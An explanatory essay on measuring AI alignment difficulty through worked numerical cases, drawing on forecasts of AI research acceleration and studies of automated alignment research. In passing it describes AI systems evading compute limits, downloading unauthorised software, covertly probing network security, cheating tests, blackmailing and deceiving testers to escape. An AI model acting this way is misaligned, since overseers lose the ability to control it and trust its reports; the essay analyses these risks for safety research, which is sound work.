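# When measures of AI alignment difficulty disagree: effort, technique and deadline compared in worked cases

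## Three ways of saying how hard it is to align AI

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, reliably enough that people can trust it when it is very capable. The task exists because developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, and the developers then have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to aim for. A wrong inference does little harm when the system is weak, because people notice the bad behaviour and correct it, but they may not notice it when the system is more competent than its overseers. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily detects a novice's bad moves but a novice can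 hardly detect a grandmaster's.

Researchers disagree a great deal about how hard it is to align AI, partly over facts and partly because "hard" can mean different things. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a single central effort to build very powerful AI, notes that there is little scientific consensus on the question. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports several views. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist, fears that too little time remains to learn from mistakes. The first claim is about method, the second about labour and the third about time. A person could believe without contradiction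 that present methods suffice, that applying them properly takes an enormous amount of work, and that nobody will finish the work before it matters. Whether that person would call alignment easy or hard depends on which of the three they had in mind.

Three measures keep such claims apart:

- Required effort is the total research labour needed to solve the problem, in person-years. One researcher working for a year does one person-year, and AI systems that do an equivalent amount of research count the same.
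- The technique threshold is the least sophisticated method that suffices, expressed as a level on a ten-level scale by the researcher Sammy Martin.
- The chance by the deadline is the probability that researchers solve the problem before anyone builds the systems that need the solution.

All three measures apply to a "world", which in discussions of alignment means a complete hypothetical situation, covering what the alignment problem is like, who works on it, and how much time they have. Nobody knows which world is the real one, but every quantity in an invented world is fixed, so we can work out all three measures and see whether they agree.

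### Olah's graph

The best-known picture of the disagreement is a graph that Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted in 2023. Its horizontal axis runs from easy to hard and has five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP, and impossible. Curves show how people with different views distribute probability across this range. The range matches Anthropic's strategy, since *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a research programme for scenarios in which safety is anywhere from easy to extremely difficult.

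The steam engine stands for practical engineering that inventors got right by long tinkering. Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon, stands for engineering on a scale that only a government would pay for. P versus NP is an open question in theoretical computer science, which Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) explains as whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking the completed grid takes seconds. Computer scientists have tried for 55 years to settle whether that gap is unavoidable.

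People in the field use these labels in their work. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), writes that if researchers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, alignment is a trivial or steam-engine problem. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

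But the axis has no unit, so readers interpret it in incompatible ways. The comments on Michael Dickens's *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026), in which he doubts that humanity would survive even a problem of that size, include several examples. One commenter took the graph to be about total effort and suggested that the axis could be crudely relabelled in person-hours. Another took "steam engine" to be about technique, meaning that today's training and testing methods, or similar ones, keep working all the way up to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). A third thought the label marked worlds in which developers can correct their mistakes and do not have to succeed on the first try.

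*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the person-hours reading. Its author had AI models roughly estimate the labour behind each label, counting only safety work for the steam engine, and made a comparable estimate for alignment research so far.

| Task | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
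| P versus NP, if someone solves it | 6,000–60,000 | 55 years so far |
| AI alignment and safety to date | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years so far |

P versus NP sits to the right of Apollo on Olah's graph, but its estimated labour is roughly a hundredth of Apollo's, about level with steam-engine safety. That estimate combines the perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years mathematicians have already put in with an admittedly arbitrary guess at how far along they are. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, P versus NP would remain well below Apollo. The post concludes that the axis roughly tracks work up to Apollo, and past Apollo tracks how far a problem needs a shift in thinking that money and extra people cannot easily bring about.

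The label "as hard as P versus NP" has another weakness as a measure of difficulty, which became plain in November 2026. It means little unless one says who is trying to solve the problem. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* mentions one promising approach to P versus NP, which compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. There are efficient shortcuts for computing the determinant, and in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model proved the conjecture and that computer checkers accepted the proof. Axios reports a competing proof from OpenAI. P versus NP itself is still open, but a problem that resisted human mathematicians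 for decades can be solved once the researchers are machines.

### Required effort

The effort measure follows a simple model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), which treats a problem's difficulty as a threshold, D. The problem stays entirely unsolved until people have spent D resources on it, and then it is completely solved. Required effort is this threshold measured in research labour. It is attractive because one can add it up, compare it with what other projects took, and plan a budget around it.

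Nobody can observe D in advance, though, and failure is a poor guide to it. Nicholas Wu, in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), models a person who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. When an approach fails, the person can't tell from the failure alone whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard. Alignment researchers are in the same position. If most of their work so far is relevant to the systems that matter, then several thousand person-years without a solution show that the problem needs more than that. If most of it went into approaches that will never work on such systems, those years show almost nothing about how much labour a good approach would take. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* attributes roughly the second view to many of the people who compare alignment with P versus NP, and rejects it, arguing that safety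 in most fields comes from many layers of precautions and rarely from one discovery.

Counting AI labour in person-years requires an estimate of how many human researchers an AI system is worth. AI systems already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they worked on ten known kinds of failure. The study included a comparison with 28 human participants, each of whom had at least a year of technical experience in AI safety and a paper on the failure in question. Public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can score all the tasks, and according to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. An AI system might therefore be worth many researchers on one part of the problem and very few on another, so a single total in person-years requires a separate estimate for each part.

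### Technique threshold

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) replaces Olah's historical labels with methods. Each level corresponds to a technique, and a world belongs to the lowest level whose technique is enough to align AI there.

| Level | Least sophisticated method that suffices |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without any special effort: models do the common-sense version of what people ask |
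| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: AI-generated feedback supplements the human ratings |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps people to judge work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants help to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the model's internal workings |
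| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory, worked out in advance, of how models generalise from their training |
| 9 | A new paradigm that replaces deep learning, the technology behind all current leading models |
| 10 | None, because alignment is impossible |

Martin discusses two standards for whether a technique is enough. The stricter one requires the technique to keep working however intelligent the system becomes. The looser one requires it only to align systems strong enough to reduce the overall danger from AI, for instance by safely doing alignment research themselves. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, is among those who think the looser standard is sufficient. Martin's scale covers techniques that work on increasingly powerful or adversarial systems, so a reader who assigns a level should have a particular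 strength of system in mind.

Level 3 is the highest level at which good behaviour is good evidence of alignment. Human ratings are too sparse and unclear to cover every unusual case, so developers write down principles, have an AI model judge answers against them, and train on its judgements in addition to the human ratings. Systems that misbehave at this level do so fairly openly. Martin's follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), describes an automated research system that tried to get round limits on its computing time and download unauthorised software. Its objective rewarded finished research but included no limit on resources. The system did not try to exploit blind spots in its oversight, and its overseers caught it. Quick repairs usually work at this level if developers make them consistently and progress is not too fast for them to keep up, though a hasty or careless developer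 can still fail.

Past level 3, Martin assumes that a system which understands its own situation and earns perfect marks from human judges has probably learned to produce whatever the judges approve of. Better judging may still fix this at levels 4 and 5. It does not at level 6, even when the judges are superhuman, because the system behaves well as part of a longer plan. The follow-up describes a hypothetical program that schedules factory work. It produces excellent schedules, but it also uses a little of its processing power to study the factory's network security, because training has accidentally made it want more computers. It passes up small opportunities and waits for one that is sure to succeed. Someone watching only its behaviour would notice nothing until it was too late. Overseers in a level-6 world therefore need interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They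 look for internal processes that accompany deception, such as a suspicious amount of computation on a simple question, and penalise them in training.

At level 8, experiments stop helping. Martin adopts researcher Nate Soares's idea of a "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly gains new concepts and much wider abilities, and the techniques that aligned its predecessors no longer work. Researchers then can't use weaker systems to learn about stronger ones, and the stronger ones are too dangerous to experiment on. They would need to understand beforehand how models extend what they learn in training to new situations. The follow-up describes a fictional company that spends years removing deception from systems up to human level, then applies the same methods to its most advanced system. That system responds by developing a subtler form of deception. The follow-up calls this "illusory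 progress" because the methods did work on the earlier systems but that success didn't help align the most advanced one.

The levels are ordinal, so level 6 is harder than level 3 but not necessarily twice as hard. Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, and he is open to correction about the order. In 2023 he placed the methods developers were applying to leading models between levels 2 and 3, with substantial research under way on levels 4 to 6. Automated research on known alignment failures has since brought part of level 5 into practice, at least for failures researchers can measure.

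Martin defines difficulty as "the degree of complexity and effort required" to guide an AI system well enough to avert the danger. Complexity and effort are separate quantities, and his table sorts worlds only by complexity. The follow-up argues that the same amount of progress takes much more effort at level 7 than at level 3, and that the effort needed to check whether a technique has worked rises exponentially with the level. If that always held, required effort and technique threshold would put worlds in the same order, and a single number could stand for both. This is a reasonable expectation for typical cases, but the definition of a level doesn't guarantee it, and the estimates for Apollo and P versus NP show how an abstract problem can need far less labour than a concrete one.

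### Chance by the deadline

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* urges any centralised AGI project to forecast whether it is on track to align its systems before they arrive. This forecast needs more than a total of person-years, because adding researchers doesn't speed up work in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

The model used here for every world splits the work accordingly. Serial time, L, is the number of years of work whose steps must follow one another. Divisible work, P, is the number of person-years that many researchers can share while working at once. If n researchers are available, the divisible part takes P/n years, and the median time needed is

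m = L + P/n

The actual work is as likely to take longer than m as shorter. Required effort is the P person-years plus the labour of whoever works through the serial steps. If four people each follow a separate five-year chain of reasoning at the same time, they contribute 20 person-years, but L is five years.

Research seldom keeps to its schedule, so the model gives the actual time a lognormal distribution with median m, in which one standard deviation is a factor of two. The work is as likely to take more than 2m as less than m/2. There is about a 68% chance that it takes between m/2 and 2m, and about a 95% chance that it takes between m/4 and 4m. The chance of long delays raises the mean to about 1.27m, which is one reason to use the median.

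The deadline, T, is the number of years until someone builds the systems that need the solution. To get from T and m to a probability, count in doublings. The logarithm to base 2 of the actual time follows an ordinary bell curve, with its middle at log₂ m and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers finish in time if the actual time is no more than T. On the scale of doublings, T lies log₂ T − log₂ m above the middle of the curve, which equals log₂(T/m). Hence

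chance by the deadline = Φ(log₂(T/m))

Φ, the Greek letter phi, stands for the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, where one measures the point in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so Φ(0) is 50%. Five values are enough for most purposes:

| Deadline compared with the median time needed | Chance by the deadline |
|---|---|
| T = m/4 | 2% |
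| T = m/2 | 16% |
| T = m | 50% |
| T = 2m | 84% |
| T = 4m | 98% |

In an invented world, alignment needs 300 person-years of divisible work and no serial time, and 100 researchers have six years to do it. The median time to finish is m = 0 + 300/100 = 3 years. The deadline is twice that, so log₂(6/3) = 1 and the chance of finishing by the deadline is 84%. With a three-year deadline, the chance drops to 50%, although the required effort and the sufficient technique are unchanged. If the deadline is six years but alignment also needs three years of serial work, the median rises to six years and the chance is again 50%. Doubling the researchers to 200 lowers m to 4.5 years and raises the chance to 66%. No number of researchers can raise it above 84%, because the serial work alone has a median of three years.

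The formula does not include the technique threshold. A more sophisticated method may well need more serial time or more total labour, but the formula reflects this only through a larger L or P. The formula also assumes that the n researchers are equally productive, that their number stays constant, and that the divisible work splits among them without loss, although real teams lose time to coordination.

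A factor of two is a narrow margin for research on a problem this unfamiliar. For problems whose difficulty people do not know even to an order of magnitude, the Global Priorities Project suggests that no tenfold range should hold more than 30% of the probability. The lognormal assumption here puts about 90% into the tenfold range around m. To meet the 30% limit, one standard deviation would have to be a factor of about 20, and the 84% in the example with no serial time would fall to 59%. Widening the spread in this way moves every answer towards 50%. The narrow margin is defensible within a single world, where the amount of work is stipulated and only the ordinary luck of research is uncertain. It does not describe what anyone knows about the real world, where people are also unsure which values of L and P apply.

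### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats alignment as either solved or unsolved, as does the threshold D. The Global Priorities Project concedes that this all-or-nothing model is not always a good one. The simplification matters for alignment because the work may be only partly done at the deadline. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the field at about 10% of the way to a solution, or perhaps 20% excluding the painstaking detailed work. With the field growing by about a fifth each year, that becomes 25% to 50% after another five years. The formula counts half a solution at the deadline as a failure, although unfinished work may reduce the danger or give people evidence strong enough to justify more time. Hubinger recommends research on control, meaning measures that make it as difficult as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage alignment research. He values it as a second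 layer of defence in case the main problem is not solved in time.

A more dangerous omission is the case in which researchers wrongly believe they have succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a programme of AI-run alignment research can fail. The researchers may find no solution and know it, in which case they can hold the system back. Or their safety assessment may contain undetected errors, in which case they confidently release a misaligned system. The formula counts both outcomes as missing the deadline.

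Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give a specific reason to expect false confidence. Researchers cannot safely test whether a very powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty in test conversations, and then judge what the results imply. People make systematic errors in such judgements. AI systems trained to win human approval will, when they do research, tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. When copies of one model produce most of the evidence, they share errors, so ten reassuring studies may provide little more evidence than one. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but here they may not surface until the system is released. This argument concerns future research, and its evidence from current models is of errors that people did catch. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to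 cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. The argument does not depend on AI systems intending to deceive anyone, and it matters most if the technique threshold is high, because solutions are then hardest to check.

Finally, the formula needs a single number for the deadline, which nobody knows. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* assumes between five and 20 years. If the median time needed were ten years, the chance of success by the deadline would be 16% with five years and 84% with 20. To include this uncertainty in the calculation, suppose that people also know the deadline only to within a factor of two, and that errors about the deadline are independent of errors about the work. The combined standard deviation is then √2 doublings, and the 84% in the example of 300 person-years falls to 76%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because faster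 progress in AI brings the deadline nearer and also supplies better AI researchers to work on alignment. Hubinger warns that, in a race between developers, those researchers could arrive so late that they have no time left to do the work.

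## A modest technique with too little time

In the short-deadline world, the only difficulty is the timetable. Constitutional AI, the level 3 method based on written principles, is enough to align systems of any strength, and developers already know how to use it, but they still need time to apply it. A team of 200 people trains a model, tests it in every unusual situation they can think of, finds out why it misbehaved in some of them, revises the principles and trains it again. Each round depends on what the last one revealed. Together the rounds take 1.9 years, perhaps as six rounds of just under four months each. The team can divide up another 20 person-years of separate tasks, such as writing test cases, and finish them in a tenth of a year. All these numbers are hypothetical.

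The median time needed is therefore

m = 1.9 + 20/200 = 2 years

Someone will build the systems that need the solution in one year, so

chance by the deadline = Φ(log₂(1/2)) = Φ(−1) = 16%

The required effort is 200 × 1.9 + 20 = 400 person-years. By the lowest estimate in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, nine times as much labour has already gone into alignment and safety. Failure is about five times as likely as success in this world, even though it would count as easy by effort or by technique.

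Hiring more researchers barely helps. The chance is 17% with 400 researchers and 18% with an unlimited number. At the end of the year, a team working at the median pace is about halfway through. Its model still misbehaves in ways the team's own tests reveal, and the team knows how to keep repairing it.

### Hubinger and Dickens on an easy problem

Evan Hubinger and Michael Dickens disagree about a world much like this one. In Hubinger's steam-engine case, from *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, all the misbehaviour is easy to detect. His examples are reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own takes harmful steps such as blackmail. The misaligned behaviour he had seen by November 2025 was of this kind. Models wrote out their bad reasoning and hid it badly or not at all, and researchers could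 bring out the misbehaviour with staged scenarios. If nothing worse appears, Hubinger thinks failure is possible but does not expect it, and he says it would be "particularly embarrassing".

This is a judgement about competence, and Hubinger attaches no date to it. His worries about running out of time concern harder problems, the ones he hopes AI researchers will eventually solve. His confidence about the easy case therefore doesn't settle what happens if the easy work takes two years and only one year is left.

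Dickens replies in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that people would probably still die. He asks the reader to imagine being an engineer in 1765 who has seen steam pumps, has to build a steam-powered vehicle, and will die if anything is wrong with it. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built such a vehicle in 1769, after four years of work. He left out brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall.

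Dickens describes two quite different ways that disaster could happen even if alignment is easy. In one, the short-deadline world, the leading developer knows how to align a superintelligence, but the work takes time. The developer skips it, either because a competitor might build one first or because the chief executive wants power.

In the other, a developer aligns a model that is not quite powerful enough to be dangerous and then scales it up. The alignment methods stop working on the new model. Small adjustments would fix them, but the new model is capable enough to pass the tests that caught its predecessor, and it escapes before anyone can make the adjustments. This cannot happen in the short-deadline world, because a model that deceives its testers belongs above level 3 on Martin's scale.

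Dickens's critics focus on this escape scenario. One commenter objects that Olah's graph, read charitably, already includes such trouble in its measure of difficulty, so a problem that allows no second try is harder than a steam engine. Another asks how Dickens gets from "possible" to "likely". If current approaches work, developers will have trained many slightly weaker systems of similar design before they train a superintelligence. New catastrophic faults could appear at any step, but that doesn't make them likely when the last few steps produced none.

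Some alignment researchers also expect to get more than one try. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. In his view, new models need too much capital, improve too slowly during training, and have so far followed one another too smoothly for that to happen. Jan Leike likewise argues that safeguards can develop step by step alongside the models, though he adds that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

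These are reasonable answers to the fear that methods will suddenly fail, but they don't help with a developer who rushes. Second tries are useful only if there is time to make them, and in the short-deadline world the repeated tries are what take 1.9 years. Leike himself distinguishes between a problem that can be solved and one that has been solved.

Dickens does not rely mainly on rushing either. If alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, he gives an off-the-cuff 10% chance that misalignment causes human extinction. He calls this ludicrously high, but it is far below "probably". His title therefore depends mainly on methods failing to carry over. The short-deadline world can't be used to support the title, because its 84% chance of failure follows from a stipulated deadline of one year. How seriously to take the rushing developer depends on how much time there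 really is.

### How near the deadline may be

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). METR estimates that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. An index of benchmark scores gives 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause and thinks the use of AI in research probably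 accounts for most of the speed-up.

An acceleration of this size is enough to produce the short-deadline world from a more comfortable one. Suppose that alignment needs a median of two years, as before, and that at the old pace the dangerous systems were also two years away. The chance of success was then 50%. If AI progress speeds up and alignment work does not, the deadline shrinks and the chance falls with it:

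| Pace of AI progress | Deadline | Chance by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 2 years | 50% |
| 1.3 times as fast | about 18 months | 35% |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 16% |
| 3 times as fast | 8 months | 6% |

If AI also halved the time that alignment takes, a doubled pace would leave the chance at 50%. Extra AI labour alone would not achieve this, because so little of the work can be divided. The rounds of training and testing would have to get shorter too, and there is some reason to think they could. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training Anthropic completed in July, in August–September and in September–October 2026, which is faster than one every four months. AI systems can also already do useful work on alignment failures that researchers know about and can measure, and all the failures in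 this world are of that kind. But each new model must be tested and repaired, so producing models faster does not automatically leave more time for either task.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several reservations METR has about its estimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and is not confident in that conclusion. In staff polls, Anthropic employees put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times. METR gave these polls little weight because people answered with little effort and one person's gain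 doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and notes one of them, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That conclusion points to a somewhat longer deadline.

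*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives dates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. If the solution is needed for the superhuman researcher, a deadline one year from December 2026 is close to what these forecasters expect.

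Their estimates come from several methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the judgement used to choose good research ideas, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can handle gives late 2027, and a similar extension of employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 if the forecasters keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress.

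These results are not fully independent, because METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the new forecast. An error in the assessment would therefore affect the forecast too. The full model had also done badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave a probability below 4% to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's data. The forecasters are still unsure why, and they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

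The same group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. According to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, by January 2026 it had delayed its forecast for fully autonomous programming from 2027 to the early 2030s and expected superintelligence in about 2034. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer from late 2029 up to mid-2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

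With forecasts this unstable, it makes sense to treat the deadline as uncertain too. If people in the short-deadline world know the deadline only to within a factor of two, the chance of success rises from 16% to 24%. The uncertainty helps because a team that is likely to be late has more to gain from a later deadline than to lose from an earlier one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. Slow adoption across society lengthens the deadline for alignment researchers if the danger first comes from hospitals, banks and ministries relying on misaligned systems, but not if it first comes from a misaligned system doing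 research inside the company that built it.

Their argument about capabilities challenges a one-year deadline more directly. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly. Most attempts to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including METR's index, use the checkable kind. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A superhuman researcher would have to be good at open-ended work, so if the gap persists, such a researcher will arrive later than the trends suggest. These were first results, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. At present the results are a good reason to doubt that a superhuman researcher will arrive in 2027, but they are too weak to justify ruling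 it out when planning.

### Is a deadline part of the difficulty?

One could accept all this evidence and still deny that it bears on how hard alignment is. A proof does not become harder because the exam ends at noon. By the same reasoning, alignment in the short-deadline world is an easy problem with too early a deadline, and calling it "hard" confuses difficulty with lack of time. The commenter on Dickens's post who read Olah's axis as person-hours took a similar position.

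The objection is right about the deadline, T, which depends on how fast companies develop AI and could change without any change in what alignment requires. But the serial time the work needs is a feature of the problem, and it matters when there is a deadline. Another invented world needs 400 person-years of work, as the short-deadline world does, but all of it is divisible. With 200 researchers, the median time needed is two years in both worlds, and both have a 16% chance of meeting a one-year deadline. With 4,000 researchers, the fully divisible work takes about five weeks and is almost certain to be done in time. The chance in the short-deadline world rises only to 18%, because most of the added researchers have nothing useful to do. The two worlds have the same deadline, staff and required effort, so the difference in their chances must come from the problem.

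Some critics of Dickens say that having no second try would make alignment harder than a steam engine. The number of tries depends on the time available. If each round lasts just under four months, a one-year deadline allows three rounds and a four-month deadline allows one. A team with four months therefore has to get everything right the first time, although only the deadline has changed. Critics who count the lack of a second try as difficulty have little reason to exclude the lack of time that causes it.

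A short deadline doesn't have to count as making a problem "hard". A historian comparing alignment with Apollo as a feat of engineering might reasonably leave the deadline out. But Hubinger's claim that he does not expect people to fail is a prediction about whether they will finish, so it has to take the deadline into account.

### Would a sensible developer wait?

The other objection is that the arithmetic is right but the story is implausible. In the short-deadline world, a developer who is halfway through the repairs can see that the model still misbehaves and that more of the same work will fix it. A sensible company would then postpone the deadline and finish the repairs.

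Some leading AI companies say they want more time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures can catch up, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it.

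If every developer did wait, the deadline would no longer be one year, and the 16% would no longer apply. The objection is therefore quite good advice to the people in the short-deadline world, but they may not take it. One developer can postpone only its own system, while the deadline depends on whoever builds such a system first, so pressure from rivals can lead a company to go ahead when it would have preferred to wait.

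It also matters whether the company delays internal use of a model or only its public release. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased ones that its own staff use. A developer could withhold a misaligned model from the public, believe it was being patient, and meanwhile have the model help design its successor. If the model's main danger lies in AI research, withholding it only from the public does not delay that danger.

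The record so far gives limited support to either side. Anthropic's progress doubled in the year its chief executive came to call for a slowdown, but most of that year came before the essay, so the doubling is poor evidence of how the company behaved afterwards. Dickens's more modest complaint, that no leading AI company has credibly shown it would do the right thing when the time came, is harder to answer. Stuart Russell, an AI professor quoted in Transformer, believes that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors.

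Even a patient developer would have to recognise its situation, and outside an invented world nobody would tell it that a level 3 technique suffices or that six rounds are needed. After three rounds the common faults may be gone, and the rest may appear only in rare situations that the tests have not yet covered. The developer would then have to decide whether to spend another year looking for faults it has not seen, with no guarantee that a year is the right amount. A cautious company might do it, but the case for the extra year would look much weaker to the company than to a reader who knows the numbers.

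## Heavy work that many researchers can share

In the divisible-work world there is plenty of time but an enormous amount of work. Capable models there may behave well only as part of a longer plan, so developers need advanced interpretability, level 6 in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. The research takes about 100,000 person-years, which 100,000 AI researchers can share. A serial year of integration and testing follows. The dangerous systems are four years away. As before, the numbers are invented. They give

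m = 1 + 100,000/100,000 = 2 years

chance by the deadline = Φ(log₂(4/2)) = Φ(1) = 84%

Nate Soares thinks serial work is the real bottleneck in alignment, but he gives a good example of work that many people could share. With good enough tools for seeing inside a model, he says, a large number of people could study an artificial mind and work out what it is thinking and how. He doubts that researchers will get that far in practice, but if they did, he can imagine most of the labour in alignment going into understanding the first such mind.

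This could add up to 100,000 person-years in a made-up case where a model's internal activity breaks down into 10 million recurring patterns, each standing for something, such as a person's mood or the suspicion that a conversation is a test. A researcher needs 20 hours to work out what one pattern stands for and to check the answer by altering the pattern and watching what the model does. Cataloguing them all takes 200 million hours, or 100,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each, and researchers can work on different patterns at the same time. In the final year, a few hundred researchers use the catalogue to build a detector for deceptive reasoning, train a model with it, look for deception it missed and repair it. They have to build the detector before they can test it, and each repair depends on the previous test.

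This is the hardest of the three main worlds when measured by required effort. It needs 250 times as much labour as the short-deadline world and about a thousand times as much as the slow-insight world, which needs 96 person-years of thought in chains of 24 years each. It is the easiest when measured by the chance of success before the deadline, which is 84%, compared with 16% and 2% in the other two. It ranks in the middle on the technique threshold.

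The effort measure would be a good guide if all the researchers were human. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that about 100 people were working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, an early language model, and that the number had grown sixfold by 2025. Six hundred people would need 167 years for the divisible part alone, so extra years before the AI researchers exist would achieve little, which matters for deciding when to pause. The 84% depends on having 100,000 AI researchers who are competent, can all work at once and produce results people can trust.

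### Nine AI researchers on a measurable problem

Anthropic tried a small version of this arrangement in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents an open problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A small, weak model, the teacher, judges which of two chat responses is better. A larger model, the student, learns only from those judgements, many of which are wrong. The agents had to find a training method that brings out as much of the student's ability as possible.

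The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the one the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best score were 80%, a student that reached 75% by learning from the teacher would have recovered 0.75 of the gap between those two scores. A student that only matched the teacher's 60% would have recovered 0.

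Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. They then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated computing environment. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code and send their results to a server for scoring. Each got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of training examples, and chose its own ideas and experiments. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

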